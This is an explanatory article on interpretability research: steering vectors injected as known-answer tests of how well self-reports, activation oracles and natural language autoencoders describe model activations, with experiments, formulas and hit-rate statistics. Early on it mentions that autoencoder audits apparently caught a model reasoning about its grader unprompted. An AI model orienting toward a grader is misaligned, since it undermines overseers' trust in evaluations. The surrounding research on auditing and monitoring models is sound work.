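# Injected concept vectors as known-answer tests for verbalizing activations

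## Why descriptions of activations need a test with a known answer

A known-answer test checks whether a written description of a language model's internal state is correct. While a language model reads and writes text, it computes long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Since 2024, researchers have developed several methods for turning these numbers into sentences. Some methods have the model itself describe the numbers, and others train a second model to do so. The descriptions are usually fluent and often plausible, but it is much harder to establish whether they are true, because no independent record exists of what the numbers mean. In a known-answer test, an experimenter adds a pattern standing for a known concept, such as "bread", to the model's internal state and then checks whether the description mentions bread.

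Developers commonly use descriptions from natural language autoencoders, one of the methods explained below, to audit models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). In one of the paper's examples, from the training of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, the company's researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. If a description of that kind is wrong, reading the transcript will not reveal the error.

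### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. For each token, the model carries a vector, a list of numbers, typically several thousand, from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position.

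A single number in an activation rarely means much alone. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are combinations of numbers that tend to be present when a concept is involved. For example, if a residual stream held only four numbers, the activation at some token might be h = (2, −1, 0, 1), and the direction for "bread" might be v = (0, 3, 0, 4). We measure how much "bread" the activation contains by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products and dividing by the length of v, which is 5. The result is (0 − 3 + 0 + 4) / 5 = 0.2, so the activation contains very little "bread".

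Steering means adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the notation of *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models toward chosen words, the operation is essentially

h′ = h + α · v

where α is the injection strength. With α = 0.5 the activation becomes (2, 0.5, 0, 3), and the "bread" measure rises from 0.2 to 2.7. The first and third numbers have not moved, so most of what they encoded should survive. The added piece has a length of 2.5, about the same as the original activation. A vector twice as long would push twice as far at the same α, which is one reason why strengths from different studies are not directly comparable.

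Every later layer then works on the altered vector, and a steered model tends to drift toward the concept, bringing up bread unprompted. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarizes how early optimism about steering cooled as researchers found that it works well for some concepts and datasets and poorly for others. Known-answer tests instead use the same operation to place known content inside the model and see whether a reader finds it.

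### Two kinds of reader

The simplest way to get a description of a model's activations is to ask the model about its own internal state, which requires no extra training or equipment. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, explains why conversation alone cannot show that such a self-report is genuine. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing introspective talk whether or not anything inside them supports it. Even an accurate self-report may not be based on the model's internal state. For example, a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model could be repeating a sentence it learned in training.

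The alternative is a verbalizer, a separate model that takes activations as input and describes them in words. Two methods from 2024, PatchScopes and SelfIE, did this without extra training by inserting an activation into a model's input or one of its intermediate layers and having the model generate text. Training the verbalizer to describe activations works substantially better. Recent work mostly uses one of two designs.

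An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study and fine-tune it to accept activations alongside ordinary text. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one activation to the residual stream at each placeholder:

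h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the activation under study, and the double bars stand for length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives v's direction but not its original length. The oracle takes in every activation this way, whether or not anyone has altered the tested model. This step resembles injecting a concept vector into the tested model, but the two are separate.

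Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some come from conversations in which the studied model had a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle learns to answer questions about that prompt from the activations. Others recast seven existing classification tasks as yes-or-no questions. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in a text. This task needs no human labels, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. In every case the training answer comes from something already known about the text. The oracles generalize beyond this training, but Karvonen and colleagues also observed frequent wrong guesses, and the oracles are not trained to express uncertainty.

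A natural language autoencoder works without questions or known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the studied model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, cut off at the layer under study, produces an estimate of the original activation from that description alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have carried information about the activation.

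Training has two stages. In the first, a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each, and the descriptions that lead to the smallest squared error earn the highest reward. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time.

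The usual score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstruction does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated ended at 0.6 to 0.8. No step of the reinforcement learning compares the description with the facts.

### Invented details and lucky guesses

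Errors are easy to spot when a description makes claims about the text the model was reading, since anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on a passage about Korean historical records. The description referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a specific source that the passage never mentions. As is usual, the description got the theme right but invented a detail. For the same autoencoder, Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, cite accuracies of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

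Smaller open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which the source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation gave his actual full name as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell. Across four publicly released autoencoders, they found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of claims. That range probably overstates the share of false claims, because the judge saw only the text. A claim that the text does not support could still be true of the activation, for instance if the activation encoded a guess about the author. That is hard to argue for the wrong names in the example, since the text states the real one.

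More training of the same kind does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and saw unsupported claims increase as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's run on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the plausibility of the claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Bazzani and Mossing did reduce false claims by adding a judge that rewards true statements and penalizes false ones, but the judge can only assess statements that can be checked against the text.

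The reconstruction score reveals little of this. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction often did not change. In one released autoencoder, the reconstruction depended on as few as about 2% of the specific claims. Zhang and Turner warm-started an autoencoder on deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

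Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. If the words "bread" and "ocean" were swapped in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions at face value would be wrong about both concepts. A good reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean.

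Activation oracles also hallucinate. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, used an oracle to probe a model working on a problem about arranging plates in a circle. When they asked the oracle what alternatives the model was considering, it gave arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training recipe but still report frequent hallucination.

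A correct description can also mislead, because the verbalizer may have produced it without using any information about the model's internal processing. Activations carry much information about nearby text, and a verbalizer can recover that text and answer from it, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model given only the input text matched or beat the verbalizers on a set of standard tasks. A verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues questioned oracles about politically sensitive facts that Chinese models conceal, the oracles did as well or better when given no activation.

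Jakkli and colleagues also tried to separate the text from a model's internal state. They had the model solve puzzles with complete information and the same puzzles with a key fact missing. They then copied neutral phrases word for word from its solutions to the complete puzzles into its solutions to the incomplete ones. They used the oracle to classify, from the activations at those phrases, whether the model lacked information. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

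Anthropic warns in its summary of the oracle research that a model may have registered several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and that the oracle may draw that conclusion itself and present it as the model's belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question gives the oracle a cue to guess from, which is one reason they give more weight to unprompted descriptions.

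Checking against the source text cannot resolve these doubts, because the most useful claims are about what the model represents but does not write down. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, there is no ground truth for activations in general. One workaround is to train a secret into a model and see whether a verbalizer finds it. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. This provides a known answer, but every new secret requires more fine-tuning. Adding a concept vector takes one line of arithmetic, and the experimenter can change the concept or the strength between trials, or leave the vector out.

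### One trial and its twin

Lindsey's experiments on Claude models supply the basic pattern for self-reports. A single trial runs as follows.

1. **Choose a concept.** Take "dust". The experimenter obtains a vector for it, in this case by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average over other words.

2. **Inject it.** The software multiplies the vector by a strength of 2 and adds it to the residual stream at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The injection starts just before the question and continues throughout the answer. The text of the prompt does not change and never mentions dust.

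3. **Ask.** The prompt explains that researchers may inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed a distinct sense of "dust" that felt artificially prominent.

4. **Score the answer.** Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, acts as judge. To pass, an answer must say that there is an injected thought, name the right concept, report the detection before mentioning the concept, and be coherent.

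The rule about order is needed because an injected vector can force the word "dust" into the answer, and the model could then read its own output and infer what had happened. The score also doesn't cover most of the answer. Opus 4.1 went on to describe dryness and fine granular matter taking on an unexpected importance, and the experiment can't show whether that description corresponds to anything inside the model.

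The matching control trial uses the same prompt with nothing injected. In this trial, Opus 4.1 answered that it did not detect any injected thought. If it had reported dust in both trials, its first answer would not have been evidence that it detected the injection, however well the answer matched the vector. Over many trials, the hit rate is the share of injections that the model names correctly, and the false alarm rate is the share of control trials in which it claims an injection or names the concept under test. Ten correct answers in 50 injections would be a hit rate of 20%, roughly what Lindsey measured for Opus 4.1 at its best setting.

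Using a separate verbalizer changes only the step where the model is asked about the injected concept. Bazzani and Mossing inject a concept at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, pass the altered activation to the autoencoder's verbalizer, and check whether the description names the concept. The tested model does not have to say anything about itself, and the verbalizer gets no question that might hint at the answer.

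The test also needs a matching run without the injection, and both runs should use text unrelated to the concept. A verbalizer reading activations from a passage about a bakery might well mention bread even without an injection. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, a LessWrong post, therefore used the same neutral text in both conditions. The autoencoder named the concept in 46% of readings with the injection and in none without it.

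## What makes an injected vector a known answer

A known-answer test assumes that the experimenter knows what the injected vector means. Suppose a vector labeled "bread" actually represents kitchens. A model that reports a kitchen would be describing its state correctly, but the judge would mark it wrong. If the vector represents nothing that the model uses, no report can be right. Researchers derive these vectors from the model's own activations, and every method of doing so can pick up something besides the concept.

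### Subtracting the average word

The "dust" vector in the earlier trial came from Lindsey's standard recipe. It takes the activation at the final colon of the prompt, after "Assistant", just before the model would begin its answer. That activation reflects the word, but also the chat format and the request for information. Prompts for other words share these features, so subtracting their average removes most of what has nothing to do with the word:

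v = h(word) − h̄

Here h(word) is the activation for the chosen word, and h̄ is the mean activation for 100 other words in the same prompt, at the same layer. If the activation for "bread" were (5, 4, 1, 6) and the mean were (5, 1, 1, 2), the difference would be (0, 3, 0, 4), which is the "bread" direction from the earlier example.

Lindsey injects each vector at the layer it came from, since a model may use different directions for the same concept at different layers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to 500 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They also take each vector from the exact version of the model they inject it into.

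The subtraction leaves everything that sets the word apart from the average of the others. Most of Lindsey's 100 baseline words are concrete nouns, such as desks, jackets and gondolas, so the vector for "peace" probably also contains something about abstractness in general. The vector for "bread" is taken at the final colon, where the model is about to talk about bread, so it may represent a plan to say "bread" as much as the idea of bread. Another of Lindsey's experiments relies on this. The experimenter writes an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often when Lindsey had injected that word's vector earlier in the conversation.

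Macar and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of their 500 concept vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.28, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in the same 5,376-dimensional space. Many pairs of concept vectors therefore overlap or oppose each other far more than random directions would.

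The largest shared component accounts for 18.4% of the variation among the vectors. One end of it promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other promotes words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". When Macar and colleagues added this component to the model during ordinary tasks, its answers became more assertive and less cautious. A vector for "garlic" may therefore also carry some assertiveness, which could easily affect whether a model says it has noticed something. A concept's position along this component explained about 31% of the variation in how often Gemma reported an injection. Smaller components separate concrete from abstract concepts and emotions from careers.

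### Contrasting prompts and passages

A contrastive pair is a pair of texts that differ mainly in the concept. In one example, Lindsey subtracted the activations on an ordinary prompt from those on the same kind of prompt in capital letters, and injected the difference. Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting, which Lindsey counts as a correct identification of "all caps". That is reasonable, but the pair alone doesn't show whether the vector represents capital letters or shouting, because text in capitals also conveys shouting.

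A single pair also puts every accidental difference between the two texts into the vector. Using many pairs reduces this problem:

v = (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation on the text with the concept in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ the activation on the text without it. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages for each concept. They left out the first token of every passage because it is an attention sink, a position that the model attends to heavily whatever the text is about. Differences that vary from pair to pair largely cancel in the average, but consistent ones remain. If the passages about bread were also cosier than their counterparts, the vector would contain some cosiness.

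Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also start from pairs, but they do not average the differences. One prompt in each pair is "Please talk about cats" and the other is "Please talk about anything", and both continue with the same opening of a reply. Across many such openings, they center the activations and take the first principal component, which is the direction along which the two members of a pair differ most. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, this is the unit vector v that maximizes

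Σ (v · dᵢ)²

Because of the squares, the result can be quite different from an average. Suppose four pairs have differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number tracks cats and the second tracks something that changes with the opening of the reply. The average is (1, 0), which is pure "cats". The principal component is (0, 1), which contains no "cats", because the second number varies more. The formula also gives the same value for v and −v, so the experimenter has to choose the sign separately. Real differences are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why a vector of this kind needs checking before use. The vector might also partly stand for having a definite topic, because the neutral prompt's "anything" is a vague request.

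### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

All of these methods begin with a concept and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries, called features. Nobody chooses the features in advance. To inject feature f, the experimenter takes its direction w from the dictionary and rescales it to length 1:

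h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

The direction comes without a name, so a person or a language model usually reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes a label that fits them. The label is therefore an inference from text, much like the descriptions that a known-answer test is supposed to check.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives an example of how such a label can fail. One feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B is most active in passages where an AI explains that it is only an AI, and the paper labels it accordingly. Without injection, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. If the label described what the direction does, injecting it should have kept the rate high. Instead, at a strength of 500, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher,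 and at 1,000 the disclaimer rate was zero.

On Qwen, the philosophical answers were fully coherent in only a minority of samples, so part of the change may be damage. The result was cleaner on Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting a feature with a similar label made the model speak as a collective "we". In a known-answer test, a report of philosophical musing would count as a miss under the label "AI disclaimer", although it might describe the injected direction better than the label does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite earlier work that found little causal effect behind even high-confidence explanations of single neurons. Verbalizer tests that take their answers from such a dictionary have the same uncertainty.

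### Checking the label

The most common check is to inject the vector while the model writes ordinary text and see whether the model begins to write about the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used this check to confirm that their "cat" vector made the model bring up cats. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge whether the text was noticeably about the concept, referred to it or drifted toward it. Synonyms counted, but a single incidental use of the word in another sense did not. They dropped the vector for "xylophones" because it did not make Qwen3-8B talk about xylophones. If they had kept it, every description that didn't mention xylophones would have counted against the verbalizer, even though the vector may not have represented xylophones.

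Without such a check, a missed concept is hard to interpret. When Macar and colleagues injected "silk" into Gemma-3-27B, the model never reported an injection and its answers showed no trace of silk, so the vector may have been too weak or wrong. The model never reported "irony" either, but there the failure was in the report, because the vector clearly affected the output. While denying that it had detected a thought, the model wrote that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke.

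A model can also fail to name a concept whose vector passes the check. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the prompt that worked best overall, its predictions were right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and never for "cats" or "bread". The cat vector did make the model talk about cats, so a faulty vector probably doesn't explain that miss.

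Wrong labels tend to lower the hit rate. If a vector labeled "bread" has nothing to do with bread, the model is unlikely to answer "bread" unless it often guesses that word anyway. When a model names many different concepts correctly, and does not name them in control trials, the hits are evidence that both the labels and the reports are accurate, but a miss could come from an error in either one.

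A vector that passes the check may still contain more than the concept. The "garlic" vector could make a model talk about garlic and also make it more assertive. Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings for the model other than the intended one, and suggests repeating the experiments with vectors from several methods. Steering also tests only the vector's effect on the model's output, and a reader may respond to something else. For example, an activation oracle can name a concept from a vector that barely changes the model's behavior.

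Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, compared two kinds of vector for the same concepts in vision-language models, which take both text and images and turn each image into a series of tokens. For each concept, they made one vector from Lindsey's text prompt and another from a picture, by averaging the activations over its image tokens and subtracting the mean over pictures of all the concepts. If both vectors stood for the same thing, each picture vector should have been closest to the text vector for its own concept. In Gemma-3-27B, this was true of only 4% of concepts at layer 13, a third at layer 37 and two thirds at layer 53.

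The difference affected what the model reported. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected text vectors while Gemma was answering, the vectors led it to name the concept. Text vectors never did this when injected at the image tokens, at any layer or strength, and at high strength they had about the same effect as random directions. Picture vectors injected at the image tokens of layer 21 made Gemma report seeing the object in nearly half of trials with a plain gray image. A vector can therefore have the right label for one part of the input and be close to noise in another.

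A reversed vector usually has no known answer. The opposite of capital letters is ordinary lower-case text, but the opposite of "bread compared with the average word" is the average word compared with bread, which is not a concept anyone could name. When Lindsey injected reversed vectors at a strength of 4, Opus 4.1 reported an injection about as often as it did with the originals. The words it gave for reversed and random vectors included "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", with no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. Such trials can test detection but not naming, because there is no correct name to score against. Random vectors serve only as a control for the same reason.

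### How strong is a strength of 4?

After choosing the direction, the experimenter has to decide how much of it to add. Studies report this amount as a single number, α, but in different units.

Lindsey multiplies the difference vector by strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 without first normalizing its length. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) follows the same convention with two open models much larger than Gemma, using strengths from 3.5 to 6 for Qwen3-235B and from 3 to 11 for Llama 3.1 405B.

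With these raw multiples, a strength of 1 adds the difference that the word itself made in the original prompt, and a strength of 4 adds four times that. The length of this difference varies between concepts, and varies much more between layers. In Gemma-3-27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured both the vectors and the activations they would be added to. The last two columns below follow from their measurements.

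| Layer | Average length of concept vector | Length of activation during the answer | Size of injection at α = 4, relative to activation | Raw α needed for a 20% injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 289 | 16,343 | 7% | 11.3 |
| 29 | 1,242 | 47,856 | 10% | 7.7 |
| 37 | 4,064 | 51,617 | 31% | 2.5 |
| 41 | 5,784 | 51,138 | 45% | 1.8 |

Between layers 21 and 41, the concept vectors become 20 times longer, but the activations become only about 3 times longer. At layer 21, a strength α of 4 adds a vector of length 4 × 289 = 1,156, or 7% of the activation's length. At layer 41, it adds one of length 4 × 5,784 = 23,136, or 45%, which is more than six times as large relative to the activation. Reaching 45% at layer 21 would require an α of about 26. If hits increased between the two layers at a fixed α of 4, the cause could be the layer, the larger relative size of the injection, or both. Any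 comparison of layers that sets strength as a raw multiple of the concept vector has this problem.

The injected vector's size relative to the activation matters because most current models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. A large injection therefore shrinks the model's original content as well as adding to it. If the injected vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, the sum is about 1.41 times as long as the original activation, so rescaling shrinks the original content to about 71% of its former size.

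Bazzani and Mossing fix the dose relative to the layer. They first scale the vector to length 1 and then multiply it by the median length m of the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + α · m · v / ‖v‖

Their standard strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Every token receives the same amount, so the relative dose is higher for tokens with short activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues remove this difference by using the length of each token's own activation:

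h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

With α = 0.2, the vector injected at every token is 20% as long as the activation it is added to. At layer 37 of Gemma, this equals a raw strength of about 2.5, so it is not as weak as it looks beside Lindsey's strengths of 2 and 4. Macar and colleagues injected at the same layer of the same model with a raw strength of 4, which is roughly 36% of the activation's length, given their average vector length of 4,664.

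Injecting vectors of a fixed length is simpler but makes strengths harder to compare across models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale each feature direction to length 1, so their α is the length of the injection. They used strengths up to 1,000 for the Qwen model, whose activations had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt, but only up to 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the average was 35. A strength of 10 would have been less than 1% of the average for Qwen and 29% for Llama. The relative strength also changed within a single run, because Qwen's activations were only about 840 long while it wrote its answers. An injection of 1,000 was therefore shorter than the average activation in the prompt but longer than those in the answer.

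None of these units makes the effects equal across layers or model families. In Gemma, a 20% injection is about 11 times the difference that the word makes naturally at layer 21, but less than twice that difference at layer 41. The useful strength, as a fraction, was about five times higher for Qwen3.5-35B than for Gemma. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues attribute this to a few very large entries in Gemma's activations, which Qwen's lack. In an activation such as (100, 1, 1, 1), nearly all of the length comes from the first number. An injection of 20% of that length, spread over the other three, would be much larger than their original values.

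### Which tokens receive the vector

The total dose also depends on how many tokens receive the injection. Lindsey starts the injection just before the question, so the model processes the explanation of the experiment without the vector, then processes the question and generates its answer with the vector present.

In Gemma, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues started the injection later, at the four tokens that open the model's reply, so that the concept is absent while the model reads the question. They also tried Lindsey's starting point, which added about 60 tokens in their setup. They counted a success when the model reported an injected thought, named it and did not claim to see it in the image. The late start succeeded more often at layer 37 (35% versus 28%), but the early start did better at layer 33 (19% versus 8%). Random directions did more damage when they covered the extra tokens,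 and at most 2% of answers then followed the required format.

A verbalizer test involves fewer choices because there is no answer for the injection to cover. Bazzani and Mossing injected the vector at every token of an unrelated document. To test averaged activations, they injected it at only one token in the stretch to be averaged and doubled the strength to 2.

If an injection continues during a self-report, it can force the concept's name into the answer. Lindsey's rule about order addresses this problem. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the user's question, and correct naming dropped sharply.

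Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject the vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then remove it before asking about an injection. The model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them when processing later tokens. By the time the question arrives, the concept can remain only in these stored results. The model cannot infer the answer from strange words in its earlier reply, since that reply is the same in every trial, and the injection is no longer steering it toward the concept as it answers. The design is also more demanding, because the model has to retrieve the concept from earlier tokens.

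## Noticing an injection and naming it

A model can fail a known-answer test by denying that anything happened to it, or by reporting an injection and giving the wrong concept. Lindsey's main experiment counts both as misses. Later experiments score the two failures separately, and some find models that often notice an injection but rarely name the concept.

### Lindsey's experiment in full

Lindsey first published the "injected thoughts" experiment in October 2025. He tested nine released Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt opens with a message from a researcher who has found activation patterns that correspond to concepts and can inject these "thoughts" into the model. The researcher says they will inject a thought about a specific word on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. The model's reply is a prewritten "Ok." The researcher then asks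 whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The injection started at the blank line before the words "Trial 1", which introduce the question. The concepts were 50 randomly chosen words, including "trumpets", "origami", "sadness", "algorithms" and "bread". For each combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials with randomly drawn vectors, and the model wrote 100 tokens in each. The model's word choice was partly random, so the same vector could produce a hit in one trial and a miss in another.

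Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer on the four conditions described earlier: a claim of detection, the right name, the right order and coherence. A closely related concept counts as the right name. An answer fails the order condition if it opens with "bread", or if it denies noticing anything, mentions bread and then reverses the denial.

The grading instructions are lenient in accepting "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept, which a model steered toward bread might write without having noticed anything. Such answers would inflate the score. However, the successes that Lindsey prints for "constellations", "poetry" and "algorithms" all contain an explicit claim to have detected something.

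Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers, where it met all four conditions in about 20% of trials. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well, and Claude Opus 4 reached a similar rate. With only 50 trials, the 20% rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%. It is also the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, so new trials at the same setting would probably give a slightly lower rate.

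Most trials were therefore misses. The model often denied detecting anything, especially at low strengths. With "oceans" injected, one answer read "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly reached the output, but the model did not report it as an injection. Another answer fails the rule about order. The model first denied an injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself and named amphitheaters as the injected thought.

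The kind of concept also matters. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 concepts in each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but it succeeded on some concepts in every category.

Gemma-3-27B shows a rather different pattern from Opus 4.1. Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of 500 concepts, and the model reported an injection in 38% of trials on average. It did so at least 90% of the time for 55 of the concepts and never for 63 of them. The concepts it detected most often tended to be concrete and sensory. It detected "garlic" every time and added that it could practically smell it. It never detected the abstract concepts "karma" and "skepticism", but it also never detected "pillows". Part of the difference between the models may come from the scoring,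 because Lindsey's figures count only trials where the model named the right concept, while these count any claim of an injection.

Other Claude models scored below Opus 4 and 4.1, and among them the more capable models did not reliably score higher. Lindsey also tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They reported injections so often in control trials that none scored above zero after he subtracted false alarms from hits.

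### Four probabilities

A single hit rate cannot show whether a model failed to notice an injection or noticed it but failed to name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore defines its measures as conditional probabilities. In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given", so each probability covers only the trials described after the bar.

- **Detection rate:** P(detect | injection)
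- **Identification rate:** P(identify | detect, injection)
- **Joint success:** P(detect and identify | injection)
- **Forced identification rate:** P(identify | answer begun for the model, injection)

Joint success is essentially Lindsey's hit rate, and Macar and colleagues call it the introspection rate. For forced identification, the experimenter begins the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and the model completes the sentence, so it can't deny the injection. Macar and colleagues also measure the false alarm rate, P(detect | no injection), and credit a model with detection only where its detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate.

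The invented counts below show how the four measures can differ. Each model gets 100 injections with the ordinary question and another 100 with the answer already begun.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary question, 100 injections** | | |
| Claims an injection and names the concept | 20 | 20 |
| Claims an injection but gives a wrong name or none | 60 | 5 |
| Denies an injection | 20 | 75 |
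| **Answer already begun, 100 injections** | | |
| Names the concept | 24 | 70 |
| Names something else | 76 | 30 |
| **Resulting rates** | | |
| Detection | 80/100 = 80% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Identification | 20/80 = 25% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Joint success | 20/100 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Forced identification | 24/100 = 24% | 70/100 = 70% |

Joint success is the detection rate times the identification rate, which is 0.80 × 0.25 for Model A and 0.25 × 0.80 for Model B, so both would score 20% in Lindsey's experiment. Model A usually reports an injection but seldom identifies the concept. Model B usually reports no injection, but it can name most of the concepts when that answer isn't available.

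The identification rate can overstate how well a cautious model identifies concepts, because it covers only the trials in which the model answered yes, which tend to be easier. In Gemma, it was 47% for concepts that the model rarely detected and 66% for those it detected at least 90% of the time. Forced identification avoids this selection by covering every injection. But it needs its own control, because a model that has to finish the sentence will name something even if nothing was injected, and a model that always outputs "apple" will be right whenever the concept is "apple".

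The detection rate also depends on which answers are included in the denominator. Lindsey counts a garbled answer as a failure, as do Macar and colleagues, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled and off-topic answers. If a model reported 20 of 100 injections and garbled 50 answers, its detection rate would be 20% by the first method and 40% by the second.

### Noticing without naming

Lindsey considers noticing the injection more interesting than naming the concept. He argues that once a model has said it detects a thought, it is not surprising that it then talks about the concept, because steered models tend to do that anyway. Two of his simpler prompts show that naming the concept may require little noticing. They ask the model what it is thinking about or what is going on in its mind, without mentioning injections. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 said they were thinking about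 the injected concept much more often than the other models did. Lindsey regards these successes as weaker evidence, since an impulse to say "bread" is enough to complete "I am thinking about".

Lederman and Mahowald turned this suspicion into the hypothesis that models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and that when they name the concept correctly, the name comes from steering alone. They call such a mechanism content-agnostic. To test it, they repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 words plus 771 common nouns). The main analysis covers 61,575 injection trials for Qwen and 26,272 for Llama, with Claude 3 Haiku as the grader.

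The models detected injections much more often than they named them correctly. Averaged over strengths, Qwen reported up to 54% of injections, at layer 30, and correctly named up to 14%, at layer 70. Llama reported up to 32% and correctly named up to 13%, both at layer 30. Neither model claimed an injection in control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

The models often repeated the same wrong names. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen gave, 3,542 (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. Lindsey had found a similar pattern in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, which most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it claimed an injection in control trials. "Apple" makes up only 0.003% of words in a large count of everyday English, so the models were not simply choosing words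 in proportion to their use.

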